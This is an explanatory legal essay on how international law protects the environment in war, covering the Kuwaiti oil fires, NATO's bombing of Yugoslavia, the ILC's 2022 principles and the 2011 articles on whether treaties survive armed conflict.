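Iraqi forces released oil into the Persian Gulf in January 1991. Estimates of the amount range from about 4 million to 11 million barrels. Iraqi forces also blew up wells across Kuwait's oil fields as they retreated the next month, destroying more than 600 according to the UNEP inventory that the ICRC reprints. Firefighters capped the last of them in November.

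The damage was almost certainly widespread. Soot and oil mixed with sand to form a hard crust over about 5 percent of Kuwait, or close to 900 square kilometres, and the spill fouled hundreds of kilometres of the Saudi coast. The smoke spread much further. The atmospheric scientists Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke flew through it that spring, when about 4.6 million barrels of oil were burning each day, and found that it absorbed 75 to 80 percent of the sun's radiation in parts of the Gulf region.

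The fires lasted about nine months, which would meet ENMOD's test for duration but not the Protocol's, even on the ICRC's reading. The pollution lasted much longer. Surveyors still found large amounts of oil in the sediments of Saudi salt marshes more than ten years later, and Kuwait was still cleaning contaminated soil after thirty. The damage therefore probably meets even the stricter test of decades, though nobody had this evidence in 1991.

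Severity is the hardest criterion to assess. The spill killed tens of thousands of seabirds and smothered much of the life between the tides on the oiled coast, which looks like large-scale damage to an ecosystem. But Hobbs and Radke concluded that the smoke probably had insignificant effects on the rest of the world. The fires emitted fewer particles, and the smoke was less black, stayed lower and left the atmosphere sooner, than scientists had expected. Before the fires, the astronomer Carl Sagan and others had warned that smoke on this scale might disrupt the Asian monsoon and so threaten harvests.

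The ban depends on what an attacker could expect, so these warnings count against Iraq even though they proved wrong. Iraqi commanders had good reason to foresee enormous damage, but it is less clear that they had reason to foresee damage lasting for decades, because oil spills on this scale had hardly any precedent.

Experts disagreed mainly because they gave "long-term" different meanings and had to judge before the lasting effects were known. In its 1992 report to Congress on the war, the US Department of Defense measured "long-term" in decades and doubted that the damage, although severe in the ordinary sense, met the Protocol's technical standard. Lawyers who took "long-term" to mean years could reasonably conclude that it did. The Department also argued that the negotiators had not meant to ban battlefield damage from conventional operations. This argument is weak, because blowing up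 a country's oil wells during a retreat is not a normal by-product of battle.

The disagreement had no direct legal effect, because Iraq did not join the Protocol until 2010. The Department of Defense concluded that Iraq had still violated the older ban on destroying enemy property without military necessity, which applies however severe the environmental damage is. The UN later made Iraq pay compensation on the separate ground that its invasion was illegal.

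### NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days during the Kosovo conflict. Its targets included dozens of industrial sites, and chemicals escaped from several of them, most notoriously the petrochemical complex in Pančevo, near Belgrade. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the UN court for crimes committed there, then set up a committee to advise on whether to investigate NATO.

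The committee reported in June 2000. It assumed that the Protocol covered only very significant damage, and thought that "long-term" meant years rather than months. It relied on UNEP experts who had visited the bombed sites and found serious pollution at some, but no environmental catastrophe affecting the Balkans as a whole. The experts could not attribute all the contamination to the bombs, since some sites were polluted before the war.

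The committee concluded that the damage did not reach the threshold, then examined it under the ordinary principles of necessity and proportionality. It accepted that attacks on the petrochemical industry might have served a clear and important military purpose, and recommended no investigation into the environmental damage or any other part of the campaign.

The committee was probably right about the threshold. The pollution around Pančevo was serious but concentrated at a few sites, whereas the pollution in Kuwait covered much of the country. Like the committee, lawyers tend to consider the 1977 ban briefly, find that the damage falls short, and then focus mostly on proportionality. The committee attributed the earlier disagreement over the Gulf War partly to the difficulty of assessing environmental damage.

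### Which states the ban binds

As treaty law, Articles 35 and 55 bind only the parties to Additional Protocol I, and only in wars between states. Several of the states most likely to fight large wars are not parties. The United States signed the Protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, and India, Israel, Pakistan and Turkey have not ratified it either.

When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that the new rules applied only to conventional weapons and did not regulate or prohibit the use of nuclear ones. France made a similar declaration when it joined in 2001. Two of the Protocol's nuclear-armed parties have therefore excluded from the ban the weapons most likely to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage.

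The ICRC argues that the ban also binds states outside the Protocol. Rule 45 of its 2005 study of customary law prohibits methods or means of warfare that a state intends or may expect to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. It also prohibits using the destruction of the environment as a weapon. The study found that the rule applied in wars between states and arguably in civil wars too. Wiheba reports that many states agree the ban is customary, and Switzerland asked the ILC to say so explicitly.

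The study described the United States as a persistent objector to the first part of the rule. A persistent objector is a state that consistently opposed a customary rule while it was forming and is therefore not bound by it. Wiheba suggests that this understates the American position. The US government denies that the rule exists for any state, rather than asking for an exemption for itself. Its army manual calls the Protocol's environmental provisions "overly broad and ambiguous".

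In 2007 John Bellinger and William Haynes, the senior lawyers of the US State and Defense Departments, published a longer criticism of the study that used Rule 45 as one example. They argued that the ICRC had relied too much on the manuals and statements of states already party to the Protocol. Such states may have been describing their treaty duties rather than a separate custom. Bellinger and Haynes also thought the ICRC had given too little weight to the nuclear powers, whose practice matters most for a rule that might limit nuclear weapons.

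Some parties to the Protocol object too. Canada told the ILC that Article 55 had not become customary, and France said the same of both articles. The International Court of Justice also seems to have treated the articles as treaty rules in its 1996 opinion, where it called them "powerful constraints for all the States having subscribed to these provisions". The judges would have had little reason to limit the sentence to subscribing states if they had thought the rules bound every state.

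Rule 45 therefore has wide support, but its customary status is too doubtful for a lawyer to rely on it safely against the United States. The evidence that it is customary is weakest for nuclear weapons. The objections matter less for less severe harm, because the United States accepts that armies may not attack parts of nature that are not military objectives. It is also a party to ENMOD, whose lower threshold would apply if it used nature as a weapon.

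### The Red Cross guidelines and the guidance of 2026

The ICRC's *Guidelines on the Protection of the Natural Environment in Armed Conflict* (2020) brought this law together in one document for armed forces. They replaced a 1994 set, which the ICRC had drawn up after the Gulf War at the request of the General Assembly. The new guidelines contain 32 rules and recommendations in four parts, which cover the rules written specifically for nature, the general rules that also protect it, the rules on particular weapons, and the steps states must take to implement the law and spread knowledge of it.

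The guidelines do not bind states, and the ICRC presents most of them as a restatement of existing law. Rule 2 repeats the 1977 ban without limiting it to parties to the Protocol, so a state that rejects Rule 45 of the customary law study will also reject this rule. By contrast, the guidelines state the full ban on environmental reprisals only for parties to the Protocol. For other states, they mention only a ban on reprisals against things that older treaties protect, some of which may be part of the natural environment.

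The guidelines also include recommendations that go beyond what the law requires. Besides the one on civil wars, the guidelines encourage warring parties to agree on extra protection, for example by keeping troops and weapons out of national parks and the habitats of endangered species. According to the ICRC, the main obstacle to creating such zones is that the warring parties must agree on them.

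Some armed forces already do part of what the guidelines ask. In 2023 Switzerland and the ICRC brought together government experts from more than 120 countries to compare their methods. The ICRC reports that some militaries employ environmental specialists or check maps of fragile areas when they plan operations. One state in the Sahel keeps data sheets on how its munitions affect such areas, so that its forces can choose weapons less likely to start bush fires. These measures are useful mainly for helping armies respect the ordinary rules, because very few officers will ever plan an operation that comes close to the threshold in Article 35.

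In November 2026, the ICRC's *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (2026) announced guidance from states on strengthening respect for the law of armed conflict in general, ahead of a high-level conference in Jordan in December. A day later, *Protecting the natural environment in armed conflict* (2026) introduced the ICRC's own guidance for states on applying the environmental rules. Both documents concern how states can carry out their existing obligations. They do not lower the threshold of the 1977 ban or extend it to the states that reject it.

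### Whether climate harm counts

The delegates of the 1970s were thinking of herbicides and ruined land, but wars also emit greenhouse gases. In July 2026, *War kills. It Also Warms*, published on Opinio Juris, argued that the climate system is a civilian object. If so, armies would have to consider the climate when they apply the rules on proportionality and precautions, and the 1977 ban would protect it absolutely from widespread, long-term and severe damage. In November, *Beyond the blast radius*, a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, also discussed how climate harm relates to that threshold.

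Supporters of counting climate harm can cite the ILC and the ICRC, which both hold that lawyers must apply the threshold in light of current science rather than 1970s knowledge. The ICRC adds that as knowledge improves, lawyers are more likely to find that a given method of warfare crosses the threshold. Climate change also easily meets two of the three criteria, because carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere and much of it stays there for centuries.

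It is difficult to show that the fires' effect on the climate was severe. Hobbs and Radke estimated that the Kuwaiti fires emitted carbon dioxide at about 2 percent of the global rate, which is large for a single act of war but amounts to less than half a billion tonnes over nine months. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimates that a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. By that estimate, the fires would have caused about 0.0002°C of warming, which could not by itself disrupt an ecosystem on a large scale.

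One response is to count an army's emissions together with everyone else's, since the total does the damage. Wiheba similarly asks whether the threshold still makes sense now that scientists know how moderate damage can add up to an irreversible collapse. But if the law counted emissions this way, every tank and aircraft would contribute to severe damage, and a ban without exceptions would forbid almost all modern warfare. States did not agree to that in 1977, and few would accept it now.

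Calling the climate a civilian object is also difficult because lawyers disagree about whether the environment as a whole can be an object, or only its individual parts, such as a forest or a lake. The ICRC avoided the question in its 2020 guidelines because protecting every part seemed enough in practice. That approach works less well for the climate, which is a system rather than a part that an army could target.

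The argument is stronger for the ordinary rules. A commander deciding whether to burn an oil depot could add the expected emissions to the other civilian harm in the proportionality test, without having to show that the emissions alone would be catastrophic. The extra weight would usually be small, but it could matter for targets such as oil fields, gas pipelines and peatlands, where a single attack can release a lot of carbon.

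## The International Law Commission's 2022 principles

The treaty bans of 1976 and 1977 cover only very serious harm, and they leave out most of what a government could do to protect nature before a war, during an occupation or after the fighting ends. The International Law Commission's 27 principles of 2022 cover all of these periods. They are harder to use as law than the treaties because the Commission combined existing rules with recommendations and only partly marked which were which.

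### From a UNEP recommendation to a UN resolution

The idea came from UNEP, which recommended in its 2009 inventory that the Commission examine the existing law and advise on how to clarify, codify and expand it. The Commission's history of the project, *Protection of the environment in relation to armed conflicts*, dates the start of work to 2013, when it appointed Marie Jacobsson of Sweden as special rapporteur, the member who studies a topic and proposes the text. Her three reports covered, in turn, peacetime duties, the law of war and the aftermath of war. After Jacobsson left the Commission, Marja Lehto of Finland took over in 2017 and added work on occupation, natural resources in civil wars, and the responsibility of states and companies.

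In 2019 the Commission adopted a complete draft of 28 principles, known as the first reading, and invited comments. Fifty-three states commented in the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee, and 23 sent written comments, according to the International Law Commission's *Provisional summary record of the 3571st meeting* (2022). Russia had invaded Ukraine by the time of that meeting, in April 2022. Lehto opened the debate by describing the damage there, including the destruction of oil depots and attacks on protected wetlands. Shinya Murase, a Japanese member, wanted the Commission to address Russia's violations wherever they were relevant, but the principles name no state. The Commission adopted them on 27 May and finished the commentaries, which explain each principle, on 2 August.

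The UN General Assembly responded cautiously. Its resolution of 7 December, *Protection of the environment in relation to armed conflicts* (2022), welcomed the end of the Commission's work but only "took note" of the principles, which means acknowledging them without approving them. The Assembly used the same phrase for governments' comments, including their objections. The Commission had asked the Assembly to commend the principles to states, but the Assembly only brought them to states' attention.

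The resolution contains no plan for a treaty and no means of checking whether states follow the principles. Some commenters on the draft had proposed a monitoring mechanism. Lehto thought one would be useful but doubted that the Commission was the right body to propose it. Ki Gab Park, a South Korean member, pointed out that such mechanisms are usually part of treaties.

### Before, during and after war

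The principles roughly follow the course of a war. After two introductory principles on scope and purpose, principles 3 to 11 apply generally, 12 to 18 during the fighting, 19 to 21 during occupation, and 22 to 27 in the aftermath. The divisions are loose. Lehto proposed removing "after an armed conflict" from the principle on toxic and hazardous remnants of war, partly because long wars often have no clear end. Principle 26 now requires the parties to seek to clear such remnants "as soon as possible", which could be while fighting continues elsewhere.

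The principles also cover both wars between states and civil wars. The International Law Commission (2022) explains in its commentary that it generally drew no distinction between them, and that some principles address armed groups as well as governments. This is a big change on paper, because few treaty rules protect nature in civil wars. But the law still differs between the two kinds of war, and the Commission put those differences in the commentaries instead of the principles. Pantazopoulos drew attention to this choice in his article for the Lieber Institute, which he wrote after assisting Lehto at the 2022 session and before the commentaries came out.

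### What "shall" and "should" signal

The Commission describes the principles as having "different normative value": some reflect customary law, and others recommend how the law should develop. The main clue in the text is the verb, with "shall" suggesting an existing duty and "should" a recommendation.

| Wording | Principles |
|---|---|
| "Shall" | 5 (Indigenous Peoples' lands), 7 (peace operations), 13 (general protection in war), 14 (applying the law of armed conflict), 17 (environmental modification), 18 (protection of agreed zones), 19 to 21 (occupation), 23 (sharing information), 26 (remnants of war) |
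| "Should" | 4 (designating protected zones), 6 (agreements on the presence of military forces), 8 (displaced people), 10 and 11 (businesses), 22 (peace processes), 24 (assessing and repairing damage), 25 (relief), 27 (remnants of war at sea) |
| Both | 3 (measures that states take) |
| Neither, but worded as law | 9 (state responsibility), 12 (Martens clause), 15 (reprisals), 16 (pillage) |
| Neither, introductory | 1 (scope), 2 (purpose) |

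The Commission worded principles 12 to 21, which cover fighting and occupation, as binding law, never using the word "should". It limited its recommendations to what states do before and after a conflict.

The verbs are not a reliable test, though. Principle 3 requires states to take effective measures "pursuant to their obligations under international law", and the Commission explains that this phrase limits the duty to states' existing obligations. According to Park, most states, including Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, opposed "shall" in principle 7, which covers peace operations. The Commission kept the word.

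The word "should" can also understate duties that states already have. The 2019 draft only encouraged states to help assess and repair damage after a war, and several commentators objected that some duties of repair are already binding. Lehto changed the verb to "should" and proposed mentioning the existing duties in the commentaries.

Israel (2022) objected that the Commission had combined legal obligations with practical suggestions and non-binding standards, and asked it to describe the whole text at the outset as recommended guidance. The Commission explained the mixture in its commentary but did not add that label, which would have been misleading for rules such as the ban on pillaging natural resources. The General Assembly then recorded in its resolution that the principles are recommendations to the extent that they do not reflect existing obligations. That is accurate but not very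 helpful, because a lawyer still has to check whether a treaty or customary rule supports each principle.

### Protected zones

Under principle 4, states should designate areas of environmental importance as protected zones, "by agreement or otherwise". Principle 18 protects a zone against attack only if states designated it by agreement, and even then not "insofar as it contains a military objective".

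If the two neighbours in the earlier example had agreed in peacetime to keep troops out of the marsh, principle 18 would cover the marsh. It would also support their promise, because a zone benefits from "any additional agreed protections". If the owner had declared the zone without its neighbour's agreement, principle 18 would not apply. Ramsar listing might not be enough either, because each state chooses its own sites for the list.

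An owner without an agreement could still rely on principle 13, which gives nearly the same protection by forbidding attacks on any part of the environment that has not become a military objective. A zone therefore mainly adds whatever the parties promise each other, such as a ban on placing guns there. The ICRC proposed the sentence on additional protections, and Lehto took it up because commentators had asked how the principle on zones related to the general ban on attacks.

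The 2019 draft covered only areas of "major environmental and cultural importance". The Commission dropped "major" and made clear that an environmentally important site need not also be culturally important. Pantazopoulos welcomed the lower standard, but found it unclear what protection a zone has if a state designated it without an agreement. Murase wanted to add zones around nuclear facilities because of the attacks on such facilities in Ukraine, but the final text does not mention them.

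### The Martens clause

Principle 12 is an environmental version of the Martens clause, named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate to the 1899 peace conference in The Hague. States first included the clause in the preamble to that year's treaty on land warfare. It was meant to stop governments from arguing that they could do anything the treaties did not forbid. Under principle 12, in cases that treaties do not cover, the environment remains protected by principles of international law that derive from custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

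The original clause was about people, and in 2019 a few members of the Commission argued that principles of humanity protect only human beings. The Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), a British charity, describes the dispute in *Strengthening the International Law Commission's newly adopted draft principles*. The Commission answered in its 2019 commentary that humanitarian and environmental concerns "are not mutually exclusive". In its written comments, Germany suggested a more precise answer, that "humanity" can cover nature that people depend on and "public conscience" can cover nature for its own sake.

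Germany's reading explains the wording well, but it does not make the clause much easier to apply. It would be difficult to prove what public conscience forbids in a particular attack, and lawyers disagree about whether the clause creates duties of its own or only prevents states from treating a gap in the treaties as permission. The clause is probably most useful for new weapons, which treaties are slow to cover. The International Court of Justice wrote in 1996 that it had been an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, and CEOBS urges states to consider it when they review new weapons.

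The Red Cross first proposed an environmental version more than 25 years before the 2019 draft, according to CEOBS's *UN lawyers approve 28 legal principles to reduce the environmental impact*.

### The threshold and the words in front of it

Principle 13 includes the 1977 ban on methods of warfare that cause widespread, long-term and severe damage, but puts the words "subject to applicable international law" in front of it. The 2019 draft contained only the duty of care from Article 55 of Additional Protocol I. Lehto proposed adding the ban from Article 35 because it would set an absolute limit on damage in war. Park supported the addition, but Sir Michael Wood, the British member, strongly opposed it. He argued that hardly any states had asked for it, that states would have no chance to react, and that the customary status of Article 35 was highly controversial.

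The opening words allowed the Commission to include the ban without settling that controversy. Imagine an operation that will foreseeably poison an entire river basin for decades:

- If two parties to Additional Protocol I are fighting each other, the ban applies, because the Protocol binds them.
- If the United States carries out the operation, it can reply that it never joined the Protocol and does not accept the ban as custom.
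- If a government is fighting rebels, it can reply that the Protocol covers only wars between states.
- If France or the United Kingdom uses a nuclear weapon, it can rely on its declaration that the Protocol's new rules do not cover such weapons.

Principle 13 leaves the last three replies unanswered. Pantazopoulos concluded that its opening words appear to show that the Commission did not regard the ban as customary law. They could also mean only that the Commission did not want to decide. He also noted that, as a side effect, the opening words now qualify the duty of care, which had no such qualification in 2019.

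Murase objected to the Protocol's threshold because he took "long-term" to mean decades, and thought it therefore allowed every weapon except perhaps nuclear ones. He called it "unrealistic and meaningless" to keep such a high threshold, and wanted the Commission to align it with the much lower one for environmental modification. The Commission kept the treaty wording of both thresholds.

The last paragraph of principle 13 may matter more in practice. It forbids attacks on any part of the environment that has not become a military objective. It sets no threshold of harm and does not qualify the ban with a reference to applicable law. The Commission thus agreed with the ICRC that even a bush in an empty desert is protected from attack.

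### Proportionality, reprisals and environmental modification

Principle 14 provides that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions "shall be applied to the environment". The 2019 draft also mentioned military necessity. France argued that necessity was a more general idea than the others, and the Commission removed the reference, although Park wanted to keep it.

The Commission also shortened "precautions in attack" to "precautions" because the duty covers military operations other than attacks. For example, an army choosing where to store its fuel should consider a river beside the depot.

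The Commission removed one principle in 2022, reducing the total from 28 to 27. The principle had required armies to take "environmental considerations" into account when applying proportionality and military necessity. The ICRC objected that this added nothing to principle 14, and that such a vague phrase might lead armies to apply a qualified version of proportionality to nature. The Commission moved the idea to the preamble.

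Principle 15 prohibits attacks on the environment by way of reprisals. Several states had objected that this ban is not customary law. Wood suggested the phrase "in accordance with the State's international obligations" as one solution, but the Commission left the ban unqualified. Pantazopoulos suggests this may be because the ban is better established in custom than the one in principle 13, or because the Commission simply kept a text it had agreed in 2015.

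The second reason seems more likely. The United Kingdom accepted the Protocol's version only conditionally, and even the ICRC's guidelines state the full ban only for parties to the Protocol. For other states, principle 15 is therefore worded more firmly than existing law. The Commission dealt with the disagreement in its commentaries, so readers of the principles alone would not know about it.

Principle 17 repeats ENMOD's ban on the hostile use of environmental modification techniques, but it protects "any other State", whereas ENMOD protects "any other State Party". The new wording alone would protect the many states that have not joined ENMOD, such as France, but the principle begins with "in accordance with their international obligations", and ENMOD's parties owe their treaty obligations only to each other. Using these techniques against France would therefore breach the law only if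 the wider ban had become customary law, or if the attacker had accepted a wider duty, as the Netherlands did in 1983.

The change also does nothing for civil wars, because principle 17, like ENMOD, requires harm to another state.

### Occupation

An occupation exists when a state controls foreign territory without sovereignty over it. The treaties on occupation do not mention the environment, as several states pointed out to the Commission. Principles 19 to 21 apply modern environmental ideas to the occupier's older duties.

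Principle 19 requires an occupying power to take environmental considerations into account when it administers the territory, and to take appropriate measures to prevent "significant harm". This threshold is far lower than the 1977 threshold of widespread, long-term and severe damage. If an army polluted a single town's wells while fighting for the town, its conduct would be judged under the ordinary rules on attacks, and the damage would fall far short of the 1977 threshold. Once the army controlled the town, the same pollution could easily count as significant harm that it had to prevent. The stricter standard makes sense because an occupier governs the place and has much more control over what happens there.

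The Commission clarified two points about this duty in 2022. The earlier wording could be read as covering harm only if it also threatened people's health, so the Commission changed the text to cover significant harm "including" harm of that kind. It also replaced "population" with "protected persons", a term from the Geneva Conventions that generally excludes the occupier's own nationals. Pantazopoulos thought this mattered because a state could have used the old wording to extend the protection to settlers. Park thought the narrower term made little sense for environmental protection, and he had a point, since measures such as cleaning the air benefit everyone in the area.

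Principle 19 also requires the occupier to respect the territory's environmental laws and institutions. This requirement has a firm basis in the 1907 Hague Regulations, which already oblige an occupier to respect the laws in force unless absolutely prevented.

Principle 20 goes further than the older rule of usufruct by requiring an occupier to use natural resources sustainably and with as little environmental harm as possible. An occupier that lawfully cut timber would have to consider the effects on soil and streams as well as the number of trees left standing. Murase doubted that a peacetime idea like sustainable use belonged in the text.

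Principle 21 requires the occupier to take appropriate measures to keep activities in the occupied territory from causing significant harm elsewhere. If it ran a mine upstream, for example, it would have to try to keep the waste out of neighbouring states. The duty also covers the rest of the occupied state, so that state's government could complain about pollution flowing into territory it still held. Lehto defended this principle as a specific application of the Commission's earlier articles on preventing harm across borders.

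### What the commentaries add on environmental treaties

None of the principles provides that environmental treaties continue to apply during a war. CEOBS's *2019's UN General Assembly debate on the protection of the environment* records that Austria had called in the Sixth Committee for confirmation that international environmental law "continues to apply during armed conflicts". The closest provision is principle 13, under which states must protect the environment in accordance with "applicable international law and, in particular, the law of armed conflict". Environmental treaties could be part of that applicable law, but the principle does not name them.

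Lehto thought it was too late in 2022 to add many new principles. She proposed instead that the commentary include an introduction to the part on armed conflict, clarifying how environmental law applies there.

The general commentary adds that the other rules that still apply in war may "complement and inform" how the law of armed conflict applies. The commentary on principle 3 interprets states' obligations as including treaty duties to protect the environment "before, during or after an armed conflict", whether these come from environmental law, human rights law or another field. On this interpretation, a state still bound by the Ramsar Convention during a war would have to keep taking the legislative and administrative steps that the convention requires.

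According to the same commentary, a state's duties under principle 3 depend on the obligations that already bind it, which may change over time. If two enemies had validly suspended a treaty between themselves, principle 3 would not revive it.

The Commission gives weapons reviews as a practical example. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to determine whether a new weapon would breach the Protocol or any other international rule that applies to them. In the Commission's view, these rules include applicable environmental law. An official reviewing a shell that left a long-lasting poison in the soil would therefore have to check the state's pollution treaties as well as the law of war. Thirteen states have published their review procedures, including Israel and the United States, which are not parties to the Protocol.

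Environmental treaties also affect principle 23, on sharing information after a war. Lehto pointed out that the Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants and the Minamata Convention on mercury do not treat information on health and safety as confidential. She suggested dropping the draft's separate paragraph on national defence and security and relying on the limits in existing treaties. The Commission kept a second paragraph but tied it to the grounds on which applicable law allows states to withhold information, so a party to the Minamata Convention could not easily use it to hide mercury contamination.

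All of this assumes that the treaty is still in operation. The Commission addressed that question separately in its 2011 articles on treaties, which Jacobsson cited in her 2014 preliminary report to the Commission.

### Objections from both sides

Park and Wood complained that Lehto gave the comments of private organisations too much weight compared with those of states. Park cited a proposal from the Environmental Law Institute, not from any government, to extend the principles on businesses to "high-risk" areas where war had not yet begun. In the final text, those principles cover only areas affected by an armed conflict.

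A longer argument concerned the word "natural". Additional Protocol I protects the "natural environment", and France and the United Kingdom wanted to keep that term. Belgium, Spain and the Nordic countries preferred "environment". Park feared that the broader term would turn existing rules into proposals for new ones, because its scope was unclear. The Commission adopted "environment" throughout, but its chair, Dire Tladi, told the UN General Assembly's Sixth Committee that the change did not alter the scope of the existing law (*Summary record of the 21st meeting*, 2022). His explanation answers the worry about overreach, but it also means that the change of wording achieves very little in war.

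Civil wars raised a harder problem. Wood supported encouraging governments, as a matter of policy, to apply the rules for wars between states to internal wars. He objected to presenting this as a contribution to the development of international law, because governments that feared creating a new legal duty might then refuse to apply the rules voluntarily. The Commission partly accommodated him in its commentary on principle 3, which treats applying such rules to other kinds of conflict "as a matter of policy" as an example of a voluntary measure. But the principles on the fighting itself do not use "should" to mark any part as a recommendation, and the uncertainties in the law for civil wars appear only in the commentaries.

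Israel also complained that the draft blurred the boundaries between the law of war, human rights law and environmental law. The Commission replied with its statement on lex specialis, which gives military lawyers a rule for resolving conflicts between these bodies of law, but not a way to recognise every such conflict in advance.

Other critics thought the Commission had been too timid. Dam-de Jong and Sjöstedt, legal scholars who studied the 2019 draft, praised it for bringing many aspects of environment and war into one framework, but concluded that it missed opportunities to advance the law. CEOBS regretted that the Commission had adopted no principle on the responsibility of armed groups for environmental damage. The final version still has none. Principle 9 covers state responsibility and leaves the rules on armed groups unaffected. Pantazopoulos, who coordinated a joint submission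 by civil society groups, would have liked the Commission to draw more on environmental law.

Commentators also proposed new principles on water installations and on how environmental damage affects women and men differently. Lehto suggested covering both in the commentaries instead, because the work was nearly finished. This was a reasonable way to complete a project that had taken nine years, but it left some of the most practical subjects out of the text that the General Assembly annexed to its resolution.

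Principles 13 and 17 add little to the treaties behind them, as critics who wanted more have said, but bolder wording may not have helped. The Commission cannot create binding rules, and the states that deny that the 1977 ban is customary law would probably have rejected a stronger version too. The Commission used a better method in the principles on occupation. It started from duties that occupiers already had and explained what these require for the environment, which makes it harder for an occupier to argue that the duties are new.

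### Reception and use

According to a United Nations summary, Lehto told the Sixth Committee that the states that debated the final text in October 2022 had generally received it well. Egypt, which was about to host that year's climate conference, welcomed the principles, and the ICRC congratulated the Commission on them. Argentina urged caution about treating such texts as binding.

Wood had warned that the weight of any Commission text depends above all on how states receive it. A friendly debate is only modest evidence of how states receive the principles, especially since the Assembly only took note of them. Barić Punda and Nišević attach special importance to the comments of the great military powers, whose forces would have to change the most if the more ambitious principles became law.

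The principles have at least reached the International Court of Justice. In June 2023 the UN included the Assembly's resolution in the background documents it sent the Court for an advisory opinion on states' duties concerning climate change. The UN does not endorse a document by including it.

The principles could also take effect through military manuals. The Commission's commentary lists 26 states whose manuals already include relevant rules, among them Russia, Ukraine and the United States. These manuals predate the principles, so they do not show that armed forces have adopted the Commission's text. But they make adoption easier, because a government that wanted to follow principle 14 or 18 could revise a chapter its officers already use.

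## The legal test for whether an environmental treaty continues in war

The Commission's 2011 articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, not its 2022 principles, cover whether an environmental treaty still operates between states at war. Under these 18 articles, most environmental treaties probably stay in force. That gives nature only limited protection, because a treaty in force may contain no rule about where an army may fire.

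It helps to keep three questions apart:

- Is the treaty in force between the two states concerned?
- Does one of its rules govern the act that caused the damage?
- If so, what happens when that rule conflicts with the law of armed conflict?

The 2011 articles deal only with whether a treaty is in force. The treaty's wording determines whether it governs a particular act. In 1996, the International Court of Justice considered how environmental treaties fit with the law of war, but it left much unresolved.

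### The 2011 articles in sequence

The articles are not a treaty. The Commission advised the General Assembly to take note of them and to consider a convention later. The Assembly accepted this advice in December 2011, and in 2014 it postponed the question of the articles' form until 2017, according to *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* by Caflisch, the Commission's last special rapporteur on the subject. No convention has followed.

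Under Article 3 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011), an armed conflict does not automatically end or suspend a treaty, either between the enemies or between one of them and a state at peace. The Commission based this principle on *The Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* (1985), a resolution by the Institut de Droit International, a private association of international lawyers. By contrast, a British admiralty court held in 1817 that treaties were "perishable things" and that the first hostility dissolved their obligations, according to the Commission's commentaries.

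The Commission did not presume that treaties in general continue during war, because it was not sure that this was the law. A state may therefore show that a particular war suspended a particular treaty. Articles 4 to 7 set out, in order of priority, how to decide whether it did.

Under Article 4, lawyers first check whether the treaty has a clause about war, and apply it if it does. A 1922 agreement on navigable waterways, for example, continues in wartime as far as the rights and duties of warring and neutral states permit. Most environmental treaties have no such clause.

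If the treaty has no clause on war, or an unclear one, Article 5 requires lawyers to apply the ordinary rules of interpretation. They read the treaty's words in context and in light of its object and purpose. The Commission refused to add a separate test of what the parties had intended. Drafters rarely indicate any intention about war, and governments disagreed about including one.

Article 6 applies if interpretation does not give an answer. It lists factors of two kinds:

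- **The treaty:** its subject matter, object and purpose, content and number of parties.
- **The conflict:** its territorial extent, scale, intensity and duration and, in a civil war, how far outsiders are involved.

The list is open-ended, and the Commission did not rank the factors. Some are easy to apply. An air transport agreement, in Caflisch's example, might well continue outside the areas of fighting. A treaty is also more likely to continue if many of its parties are not at war, since suspending it could affect them. An ordinary civil war should not disturb a state's treaties, but the case for suspension grows stronger as more other states take part.

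Article 7 refers to an annex listing 12 categories of treaty whose subject matter implies that they continue, in whole or in part, during armed conflict. Item (g) covers treaties on the international protection of the environment. The International Law Commission said the list creates "rebuttable presumptions". Article 3 creates no such presumption for treaties in general. A state can still show that a particular treaty in a listed category, or part of one, does not continue in a particular war.

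A state that wants to suspend or leave a treaty because of a war must then follow Article 9, which requires it to notify the other parties or the treaty's depositary (the state or body that keeps the official text). The notice takes effect when the other parties receive it, but they may object within a reasonable time. If one objects, the states must seek a peaceful settlement, and the matter remains unresolved until they reach one. Caflisch writes that the treaty continues to apply if no state gives notice. A state can also lose its right to suspend a treaty if it behaves as though the treaty were still operating.

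Under Article 11, suspension normally affects the whole treaty. But some clauses can be suspended while the rest continue if those clauses are separable in practice, the other parties did not treat them as an essential reason for joining, and keeping the remainder would not be unjust. The Jay Treaty of 1794 between Britain and the United States partly survived the War of 1812, as the International Law Commission (2011) recounted in a July 2011 draft of its commentary. An English court held in 1830 that the article letting each country's subjects keep land in the other had survived, while the US Supreme Court held in 1929 that the war had ended their right to enter the other country freely.

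Under Article 14, a state acting in self-defence may suspend a treaty to the extent that performing it is incompatible with defending itself. It may not suspend a treaty made for wartime, such as the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 15, an aggressor may not end, leave or suspend a treaty because of the war it started if it would benefit from doing so.

Suspension does not affect duties that also exist in customary law. After the war, any party can call for a suspended treaty to resume.

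### How strong the presumption is for environmental treaties

The Commission defended item (g) in four short paragraphs. It conceded that most environmental treaties have no clause about war and that they vary enormously. It also conceded that states' arguments before the International Court of Justice in the nuclear weapons case showed "no general agreement" that all environmental treaties apply in wartime. But it then quoted the Court's opinion at length and found in it "general and indirect support" for a presumption that they apply.

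The evidence that environmental treaties continue in war is thin, because the Commission cited no case of a state either carrying out such a treaty with an enemy or suspending one. For treaties on borders and other permanent arrangements, it could cite an international arbitration and several American judgments, and it described state practice as a firm basis. For environmental treaties it had only one advisory opinion, in which the judges expressly declined to decide whether the treaties applied.

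The drafting history is another reason for caution. In July 2011 the International Law Commission described the presumptions in the annex as "weak and rebuttable". It dropped "weak" from the final text but kept the passage on environmental treaties almost word for word, so the change was not based on new evidence about those treaties.

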